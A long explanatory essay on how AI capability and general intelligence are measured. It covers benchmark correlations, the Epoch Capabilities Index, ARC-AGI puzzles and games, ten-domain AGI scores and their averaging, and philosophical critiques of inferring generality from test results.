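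The same method did find a difference between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Treating these as separate abilities improved predictions by 0.062, and models that scored well on one kind of test tended to score badly on the other.

These results don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same. The openly available models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and the largest will score far above the smallest on almost any hard test. That gap could hide smaller differences between abilities, which might show up among models of similar strength. Desai and colleagues got similar results when they analysed older and newer models separately, but they acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of overall ability.

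Benchmarks may also rank models similarly partly because researchers score them in the same way. Desai and colleagues looked at tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal that used multiple choice, exact match or a language-model judge. Sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings better than testing the same concept did.

The bias test BBQ shows that a benchmark may not measure only what its name suggests. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that says "John" may be relying on a stereotype or just reasoning badly. On average, BBQ accuracy's correlation with reasoning tests was 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias tests (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A developer could therefore raise a model's BBQ score by improving its reasoning, without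 making it less biased. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one dimension captures most of the differences between models, it makes sense to give each model a single score. But averaging benchmark results doesn't work over long periods, because nobody ran the oldest models on the newest tests, and the newest models score close to 100% on the oldest tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by comparing tests through the models scored on more than one of them, a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025).

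The index gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, a model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A steep slope means that scores rise quickly around that point.

Suppose an easy test and a hard one both have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50% on the easy test. A middling model scores 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one, and a new model scores 88% on the hard one. The formula puts the middling model 20 points above the old one and the new model 20 points above the middling one, so the new model is 40 points ahead of the old one, although they have no test in common.

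In practice, Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and scores for 264 models. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Some of the record scores since 2023 are:

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
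| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At the faster rate, starting from GPT-5's score, the top score would have reached about 168 by November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about six points higher than that. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) say in *The Epoch Brief* that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but that Claude Fable 5.2's score is just one data point.

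Small gaps on the index may mean little, since the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166. Perfect scores are also a problem. The formula would need infinite capability to produce 100%, so Epoch AI's current method replaces 100% with 99.9%. On a test with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 69 points above the test's difficulty, and 99.99% to one 92 points above. The other benchmarks and the allowance for noise limit how much the cut-off affects a model's index, but Tim H (2026) warns in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice still matters.

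### What is a point worth?

Epoch AI says the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In the formula, a ten-point rise multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark (its expected score divided by one minus that score) by the same amount anywhere on the scale. The multiplier is 2.2 on WeirdML, a machine-learning test with a slope of 0.08, and 8.2 on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which have a slope of 0.21.

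Critics object that these units have no natural meaning outside the formula. Suppose we replace the index values with numbers that double every 20 points, so that 130 becomes 1, 150 becomes 2 and 170 becomes 4. If we also redraw each benchmark's curve to match, the new scale predicts exactly the same test scores. The steps from 130 to 150 and from 150 to 170 are equal on the index, but on the new scale the second is twice as large as the first. Both scales rank the models in the same order, and no benchmark result could show which scale is right.

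Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that, in formulas of this type, the researcher's choice of statistical model defines what "ability" is. Two systems with the same share of right answers can get different ability scores if they fail on different questions.

The claim that progress sped up from 6 to 14 points a year therefore depends on the scale. Linking the index to an outside measure would make the claim more meaningful. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model can complete about half the time. If that still held, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months, and 6 points a year a doubling every ten months. But the match was only approximate, and it may not hold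 for models scoring 170. To forecast progress, it is safer to convert the index back into expected scores on particular benchmarks, which don't depend on how the scale is spaced.

### Broad ability or shared circumstances?

The index can't show whether models have one general ability, because its formula allows each model only one. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what a single number leaves out, using a principal component analysis of the scores behind the index. The first component explained about half the variance, and the second was barely distinguishable from noise. The first component's share is lower than in Zhu's data, possibly because these benchmarks are more varied and include vision and games. Models that scored high on the second component were good at tasks such as operating a computer, but weaker at vision and advanced maths. The top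 five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce such data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all the abilities.

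AI history has examples of both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models, trained to predict ordinary web text, beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Much of the correlation between tests remained after the adjustments for scale and date, but this doesn't show whether the skills support each other, as they would in the deep world. A developer with more money or better data than its rivals can improve many separate skills at once, and its models will then be better across the board than others of the same size or date.

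Claude's profile is some evidence that benchmark scores rise together because developers work on many skills, not because those skills share one underlying ability. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models became excellent at coding without becoming exceptional at maths. The difference may be shrinking. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the maths scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores, while earlier versions were further behind. That could mean coding skill eventually carries over to maths, or that Anthropic started putting more work into maths.

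Benchmark scores probably rise together partly because models have a general ability and partly because developers train them for many kinds of task. The breadth of the early language models is hard to explain without some general ability, but developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries suggests they don't expect that ability alone to be enough. Either cause would produce the same correlations, so the difference hardly matters for predicting a model's score on another familiar benchmark. It matters for tasks that no developer has prepared a model for, which are part of what general capability means. If general ability drives the scores, a rising index is good evidence of progress on those tasks too, but if targeted training does, the index is mainly evidence about tasks developers chose to work on.

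Epoch AI suggests testing this with an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual, to see whether its scores follow the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual.

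## Can generality itself be scored?

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that tests of intelligence should measure how quickly a system learns tasks that nobody has met before. Outsiders can invent such tasks even if they can't see what a model learned in training. Developers can produce skill at any single task, either by programming in what they know about it or by supplying huge amounts of training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned the game, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. We can't draw the same conclusion about a chess program, because its skill may have come from its programmers.

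### Equal skill, unequal preparation

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In his formal version, a learner practises a task, receives feedback and produces a "skill program", a frozen copy of its abilities at that task. The skill program then faces new situations from the same task without the learner's help. For example, a method of training neural networks would be a learner, and a network it trained to play one video game would be a skill program.

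For each task, the measure roughly divides generalisation difficulty by the sum of the learner's priors and experience. Generalisation difficulty is how much of a good solution to the test goes beyond the simplest solution to the practice situations. Priors are how much of the solution the learner had before it started, and experience is how much useful information it received while practising. The full formula also gives more credit for higher skill and averages over many tasks.

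Suppose three systems learn a new card game and all end up winning 70% of their test games, so an ordinary benchmark would rank them equally. The generalisation difficulty is 0.5. The first system has priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.4, so it scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4), or 1. The second has the same priors but needs experience of 1.9, so it scores 0.25. The third needs experience of only 0.1, but its programmers supplied most of the strategy, so its priors are 0.9 and it scores 0.5.

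Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because Chollet defines them by the lengths of the shortest possible programs, and no general method can find those lengths. Chollet doesn't present his definition as the only correct one. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the definition, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

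### Puzzles with coloured grids

Chollet's benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, is designed to hold preparation roughly constant. Each puzzle has its own rule and comes with only a few examples. The puzzles avoid language and learned symbols, and draw on knowledge that people seem to have from birth or soon after. This knowledge includes a sense of small numbers and the ideas that objects persist, that some things act with goals, and that shapes have an inside and an outside.

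In one public practice puzzle, each example shows a grid of green lines on a black background, next to a second grid in which some black cells have turned yellow. The rule is that black cells turn yellow if green cells completely enclose them. The test taker has to work out the rule, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right.

Most people need about 30 seconds to solve one of these puzzles, but AI systems did poorly on them for years. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, the winner of the first competition in 2020 solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger barely raised scores. Scores rose in 2024, when competitors began training their models further on each puzzle's examples during the test and OpenAI introduced models that reason at length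 before answering.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used rules with several steps, and its puzzles take people about 300 seconds each on average. The foundation tried the puzzles on more than 400 people with no special training to make sure that some people could solve each one, though a typical person might not solve them all.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 competition solved 24% of the puzzles at $0.20 each. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that a year later four teams passed 85%, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%.

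Accuracy still hides large differences in preparation. In Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a small network trained from scratch on about a thousand puzzles beats many language models that had first learned from vast amounts of text. Its training took an hour and a half on one graphics card. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, reports that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. ARC Prize therefore plots scores against running cost on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, though this leaves out what the developer spent on training.

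### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to explore to work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and then plan a way to win.

Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether one program that played two of them could be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. They also had a program press keys at random for up to a million steps, to make sure luck alone wouldn't get a player past the tutorial.

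People outside the team tested every game, and the foundation reports that people can solve all of them. The baseline is the number of actions people needed on their first try. A system scores 100% if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. This scoring penalises blind trial and error, but a model can reason for hours between moves without losing points.

The best verified score was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It then rose very quickly. Faisal gives these figures for the leading models in December, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives those for the September model:

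| Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7%, for $26,000 | 99.9%, for $19,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. On the standard setup, more reasoning made it cheaper to run because it made fewer moves, and each move required another request to the model. At medium effort, it scored 38.6% and cost $48,000.

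### How much belongs to the setup?

The two columns differ in what the model retains between moves. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored badly largely because the official setup discarded this reasoning. Constantin (2026) credits Astra's 99.9% to the harness, the software around the model, in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

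OpenAI has the better argument. The adapter gives the model no information about the games, and people also remember what they were thinking a move ago. The adapter also doesn't explain most of the progress since July, when the best score on the foundation's own setup was 7.78%. But the standard setup is better for comparing companies' models, because each gets the same help.

A harness can also include advice on how to learn. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. The models reached about 99% on the public games without being retrained. In Chollet's terms, this method is a prior that the researchers supplied. The score also benefited from a retry rule. If the first model scored below 80 on a game, a stronger one tried it, and the higher score counted.

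### Did the systems learn, or did developers prepare them?

The foundation itself believes that training had prepared leading models for the first two versions, whether or not their developers intended it. Its evidence includes a reasoning transcript in which Google's Gemini 3 correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC's data files use this code for colours, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code, so the model had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training.

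A secret test set doesn't prevent this if the secret puzzles resemble the public ones. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the successful reasoning. The model may then have been trained on nearly every kind of rule in the test without having seen the test puzzles.

This kind of preparation is probably harder for the games, since the designers made them to differ from one another. The best evidence that systems learn during the test comes from the offline competition, where entrants can't send the hidden games to a company's servers. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using an open language model on a single graphics card. Its agents tested guesses about the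 rules with short runs of moves, and kept files of the guesses they had confirmed or ruled out. Frieder did not train the model on the test games.

These systems can evidently work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, which they could not do by recalling memorised answers. Their learning efficiency in Chollet's sense is unknown, because the official score counts actions during the game but not the text, programs and practice games a model learned from beforehand. Prior practice can lower that count, as it would for a person who had played ten thousand puzzle games.

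It is also unclear how far the ability extends. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the possibility that the ARC tests measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model's results impressive but expects many problems on open-ended real-world tasks. Epoch AI's November trial of office work supports this caution. In that trial, Hong found that neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard for an employee.

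The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and designs each version of its test to expose what current systems lack. The next version, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can invent new ideas. Because the definition covers every human skill, a high score on such a test can't establish that a system is general, though a low score is good evidence that it isn't.

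### An average of ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues take the opposite approach and list the abilities that a general system should have. They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from patterns in human test scores. It places a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those. Hendrycks and colleagues turned the broad abilities into ten domains, adapted human tests to each, and gave every domain a weight of 10%:

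| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| AGI score | 27% | 57% |

Other researchers quote 58% for GPT-5. The newest model in the table is from August 2025, so the table gives little information about the best systems of late 2026.

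The breakdown is more useful than the total. Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points gained, while long-term memory storage stayed at zero. A model with no long-term memory could reach 90% with perfect scores on everything else, even though it would retain nothing from one day to the next.

### What each mean assumes about generality

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that strength in one ability shouldn't make up for the absence of another. Reasoning depends on working memory, for instance, so a severe weakness in one can hold back the other. Fourati proposes replacing the ordinary average with generalised means:

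Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

The s values are the scores in n domains, and p controls how far high scores can offset low ones. When p is 1, the result is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which F1 applies to precision and recall. As p approaches negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

Suppose a system scores 90 in nine domains and 10 in the tenth. Its developers could perfect the nine strong domains or raise the weak one to 20:

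| | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine domains at 90, one at 10 | 82 | 72 | 50 |
| Nine at 100, one at 10 | 91 | 79 | 53 |
| Nine at 90, one at 20 | 83 | 77 | 67 |

The arithmetic and geometric means favour perfecting the strong domains, while the harmonic mean strongly favours repairing the weak one. Under the arithmetic mean, a one-point gain is worth the same in any domain. Under the geometric mean, equal percentage gains are worth the same, so going from 10 to 11 counts as much as going from 90 to 99. Under the harmonic mean, a small gain in the domain at 10 is worth 81 times as much as the same gain in a domain at 90.

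Each mean suits a different kind of work. If the scores are chances of success and each job needs one of the ten abilities, chosen at random, the system will succeed at 82% of jobs, which is the arithmetic mean. If every job needs all ten abilities and the chances are independent, it will succeed at only about 4%. A system with 80 in every domain would succeed at about 11% of these jobs, and its geometric mean is also higher, although its arithmetic mean is lower. If the scores are speeds, the harmonic mean gives the system's overall speed on a job with ten equal stages, where the one slow stage takes as long as the other nine together.

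Fourati doesn't choose one mean but averages the results for every p from −1 to 1:

| | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5's combined score of 24 depends heavily on how the formula treats the model's zero for memory storage. A true zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with one millionth of full marks. If the replacement were 1% instead, the geometric mean would be 39 and the combined score about 36. No memory test could distinguish one millionth of full marks from 1%, so the combined score is less precise than it looks.

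Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, about 10% and 18% for two versions of the model, are closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak support, because the scales are unrelated. Competition systems have since passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2, but that doesn't mean they would get 90% on a balanced set of human abilities.

The case for penalising gaps is stronger when the scores are on comparable scales. Fourati also applies the method to 17 benchmarks, where a score of 10% may mean either that a model lacks an ordinary ability or that the test is extremely hard. Adding one nearly impossible test would make every model look badly unbalanced.

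### Do human categories fit machines?

Psychologists found the categories of human ability by studying how people differ, and machines may not differ in the same ways. A person who can do advanced mathematics can almost always remember yesterday's conversation, but GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories.

One reply is that the categories can serve as a checklist of what people do with their minds, even if they don't describe how a machine works. Such a checklist is useful for judging whether a machine could do the same things. Chollet defends human-centred tests on similar grounds, arguing that human tasks are the only range of tasks we currently know how to assess meaningfully. Hendrycks and colleagues add that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence.

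The checklist still requires choices that psychology can't settle. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains, Hendrycks and colleagues left six physical or sensory abilities, including smell and touch, out of a list of sixteen. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a score based on the same theory, but with half the weight on sensing and movement. A program that did every mental task perfectly but had no body could get 100% on the first score and no more than 50% on the second.

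Memory raises a similar problem. Frieder's agents record what they learn about a game in files, much as people use notebooks. Testing the model without its files would show a serious memory gap that might not appear in a test of the whole system. People who want to know what the model can do by itself may prefer the first test, but an employer would probably care about the second.

### Measuring breadth instead

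Dhar and colleagues recommend measuring how well a system performs across many tasks instead of trying to measure its intelligence. They reject two common assumptions: that a fixed set of tasks can represent ability, and that success on different tasks comes from one hidden property. They define generality as expected performance on a task drawn at random from some environment. In their example, a robot prepared only for handball and badminton may fail at polo. An engineer who trains it for all three sports doesn't need a theory of athletic intelligence.

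The definition avoids arguments about what intelligence is, but someone still has to choose the environment. A model that completes 90% of coding tasks and 30% of legal tasks has a generality of 60% if the two kinds of task are equally common, and 78% if four-fifths of the tasks are coding. Because the measure is an arithmetic mean, a high coding score can make up for a low legal score.

Because averages hide differences, Dhar and colleagues also suggest looking at how success falls as tasks get harder. They measure the spread of a system's successes across levels of difficulty and use the reciprocal of that spread as a second measure of generality. A system that fails at random on easy and hard tasks alike scores lower than one that succeeds up to a certain difficulty and fails beyond it.

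This second measure, though, can give a weaker system a higher score. A system that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder scores about 3.5, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 scores about 0.11, because its successes are spread over a wider range of difficulty. The measure makes sense only alongside a measure of how difficult a task the system can handle.

Dhar and colleagues also argue from learning theory that testing on more tasks gives a better estimate of performance on new ones, provided the new tasks come from the same environment. Unlike Chollet, they don't adjust for preparation, so a developer could get a perfect score by training separately for every task in the environment. That would be fine for a company that needs only those tasks done, but the company would have to test the system again whenever the work changed.

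## Is progress on narrow tasks progress toward general intelligence?

Companies and journalists have long presented success on one task as a step towards general intelligence. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) gives several examples. One magazine later called Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, the first step of an AI revolution. IBM called its quiz-playing system Watson "a first step into cognitive systems". GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, was called a "step toward general intelligence". Deep Blue could only play chess, while GPT-3 could attempt almost any task described in words, so an argument against one of these claims may not work against another.

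### The monkey in the tree

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus described a "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. As Mitchell quotes him, this is the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" towards AI ever since their first programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

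A benchmark score can rise, and measure something real, without showing that the same method will ever reach general intelligence. A monkey that climbs taller and taller trees gets closer to the moon, and a chart of its heights would show steady improvement, but no tree is tall enough to get it there.

We can't tell from the analogy which advances are like the monkey's. In 1926 Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket rose 41 feet, lower than many monkeys climb, but it was still a step towards the moon because later engineers could build on the method. To judge a narrow advance, we need to know how far its method can be extended, which the score alone doesn't show.

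For chess, the answer is mixed. The 1997 version of Deep Blue contained 480 custom chips useful only for chess. But *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* (2021) points out that the techniques for searching through possible moves carried over to similar problems. In the reviewer's view, this is why Google DeepMind moved so quickly from AlphaGo, which played Go, to MuZero, which also plays Atari video games. These methods work on more than chess but are still much narrower than human thought. The reviewer agrees that the first-step fallacy is real and adds that researchers tend to expect progress to continue at the same rate when they should expect diminishing returns.

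### Is there a continuum at all?

Mitchell argues that narrow and general intelligence don't lie on one continuum. A chess program could keep improving indefinitely without acquiring common sense, which she considers the usual obstacle to general intelligence. Common sense includes everyday knowledge of objects, causes and other people, and the ability to use that knowledge in new situations.

She also warns against judging how close AI is to general intelligence by how hard its tasks are for people. DeepMind's researchers described Go as one of "the most challenging of domains", but that describes how hard it is for people. Charades is easy for people, but it requires acting, language and a sense of what the other players are thinking, and in 2021 it was far beyond any AI system.

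A benchmark's name can make a narrow skill sound broad. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized researchers who named a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". He suggested that they call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell extends the complaint to tests such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation, or GLUE. If GLUE had a neutral name, readers would have to look at its tasks before deciding what a high score meant.

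Ngo (2021), in a comment on *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited practice data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with little. But he thought it misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, because it was capable of few-shot learning. A user could put a few worked examples of a task into the prompt, and the model would often handle the next case correctly without further training. This ability is directly relevant to generality because the user can choose the task after training ends.

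The 2021 review guessed that if general intelligence is 100% on the continuum, chess might be 0.001% and GPT-3 about 1%. GPT-3 would then be closer to general intelligence than to chess in orders of magnitude, because it is a factor of 100 from general intelligence and a factor of 1,000 from chess. Even if these guesses were exact, the answer would depend on the choice of scale, since by subtraction GPT-3 is 99 percentage points from general intelligence and only about one from chess. It is easier to say which new tasks a system can do than how far along the continuum it is.

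Mitchell's recent criticism is closer to that question. In June 2026 she argued in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that models do extremely well on some problems and fail on others that look much the same to a person. In one example, a word problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. Researchers at Apple added a remark that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average, which doesn't change the answer. All the models they tested did substantially worse on problems with such additions. Those models are now old, but few people who could solve the original problem would fail the altered version.

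Mitchell says that skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks in people, but not in AI. This is too strong as a claim about differences between models, because models' scores on different benchmarks correlate closely. Her point does hold within a single model, since a user can't predict from its high average score which easy question it will get wrong.

### The museum of everything

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argue that no benchmark can contain all of vision or language, because any data set is finite, specific and tied to a context. They compare such benchmarks to a museum in the Sesame Street book that gave the paper its title. The museum claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, but its rooms are an odd assortment and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues criticise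 the claim that a benchmark measures a general ability to see or to understand language. They leave aside the stronger claims about artificial general intelligence.

The best-known benchmarks cover a limited range of tasks and data. GLUE's makers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and chose among them partly on practical grounds such as licensing and file formats. The tasks were all in English and didn't test how people use context to work out what a speaker means. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Even so, when a Microsoft model passed the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, in January 2021, the company called the result "an important milestone toward general AI".

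The argument is weakest where it relies on benchmarks being finite. A pollster can estimate the views of a whole country to within about three percentage points by asking 1,000 people picked at random. Similarly, 1,000 tasks drawn at random from everything people do with their minds would give a good estimate of how often a system could do such tasks. But nobody has a list of all those tasks to draw from, so benchmark makers use the ones that are easy to collect and score.

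Making a sample larger doesn't correct bias in how it was selected. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to its poll and still predicted the wrong winner of the US presidential election. This is a good reason to accept Raji and colleagues' conclusion that adding more tasks to a benchmark won't make it a measure of general ability. They recommend using benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks and studying broader abilities in other ways, such as analysing a system's errors or designing test items to probe particular weaknesses.

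Choosing tasks from a theory of mental abilities, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for their ten domains, makes the selection less arbitrary, but the results still may not hold in other languages, formats or working conditions.

### What does a passed test prove?

Roitblat (2025) argues in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that inferring general intelligence from a passed test commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Even if any system with general intelligence would pass the test, a system could also pass for another reason. A student with a perfect score, for example, may have known the subject or had the answer key.

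Roitblat applies this to a type of test meant to require common sense. In one example, the city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and the system has to decide who "they" are. A person works out that the councilmen were afraid, but a program might get the same answer only because "feared" appears more often near "councilmen" in its training text. For the ARC puzzles, Roitblat imagines that people could generate and label the possible patterns in advance, so the model would only have to reproduce their conclusions.

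As a point about proof, this is right. But evidence can make a conclusion more likely without proving it, and crumbs on one child's shirt are a good reason to suspect that child. A passed test favours broad ability to the extent that a system with broad ability is more likely to pass than one with narrow ability. Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation:

P(broad | pass) = P(broad) × P(pass | broad) / [P(broad) × P(pass | broad) + P(narrow) × P(pass | narrow)].

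Imagine 1,000 systems, of which 100 have a broad ability and 900 a narrow one. Before the test, the probability that any one of them is broad is 10%. Broad systems pass with probability 0.95, so 95 of them pass. What a pass means then depends on the narrow systems:

| Chance that a narrow system passes | Narrow systems that pass | Probability that a system that passed is broad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 720 | 95/815, or 12% |
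| 0.05 | 45 | 95/140, or 68% |

Passing the easy test barely raises the probability of broad ability above the original 10%, while passing the demanding one makes broad ability more likely than not. A system with broad ability would almost always pass either test, so the difference comes entirely from how well a system without it can do.

A narrow system is less likely to do well on novel items because it can't have memorised the answers. It is even less likely to do well if the developer hasn't prepared it for that type of problem.

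Varied tests help when tricks that worked on one test would fail on the next. After a system passes the demanding test, the probability that it has broad ability is 68%. A second test of the same kind adds little evidence, because a narrow system that passed the first will probably pass the second. If its chance of passing the second is 0.90, another pass raises the probability of broad ability only to 69%. A pass would raise it to 98% if the second test were different enough that the narrow system's chance was again 0.05.

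These calculations assume that we know how hard a test is for a narrow system, and people have often been wrong about this. According to Roitblat, Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that winning at chess would require general intelligence. Programs later won by searching through moves. If we are only 70% sure that a test is demanding, and think there is a 30% chance that a narrow system would pass it 80% of the time, the narrow system's overall chance of passing is 27.5%. A pass then raises the probability of broad ability from 10% to 28%, instead of to 68%.

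Roitblat accepts that careful experiments could show whether a competence is general. So the disagreement is mainly about which tests a narrow system would fail.

### Green, grue and legal reasoning

The probabilities compare broad ability with narrow ability, but the same scores can fit many descriptions between the two. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how general this problem is with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if someone examines it before a chosen future date, t, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue.

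Every emerald that anyone has examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first emerald that someone digs up after t should be green according to the first statement and blue according to the second. Examining more emeralds before t can't show which statement is true, because each emerald will fit both.

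Reynolds uses the puzzle to explain what is missing from many claims about benchmarks. Suppose a model does well on legal questions that come with all the relevant texts. It may be good at legal reasoning, at answering legal questions when someone else has found the texts, or at spotting patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit the score, but they imply different results when the model has to find the current law itself.

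Another thousand questions of the same kind would not help distinguish between the three descriptions, since each predicts the same results. A handful of requests without the texts would be much more informative.

Goodman's solution was to prefer "green" because people have used it successfully in past predictions. The term "legal reasoning" has some record of this kind for people, since employers have long hired lawyers partly on their exam results, but it has much less of one for AI. Reynolds doesn't rely on this solution and instead asks evaluators to state how they are extending a result to new cases, so that others can test the extension.

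Correlations between benchmark scores can also change when new kinds of AI system appear. Reynolds cites an analysis of four benchmarks by Krakauer (2026), in which a single component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and 2024, but only 64% once models that reason at length before answering had arrived. Krakauer calls the analysis preliminary, and four benchmarks are too few to confirm a second factor, but the drop suggests that correlations among today's models may not hold for future ones.

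### From a legal test to a finished memo

Getting from a test score to a claim about real work usually takes several inferences, and Reynolds argues that each can be sound while the whole is not. In symbols,

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁).

Warr(C) means that the evidence for inference C is good enough for its purpose, and C₂ ∘ C₁ means making inference C₁ and then C₂. Two studies form a chain only if one starts from what the other concludes. To check this, Reynolds compares the system, the cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period in each study.

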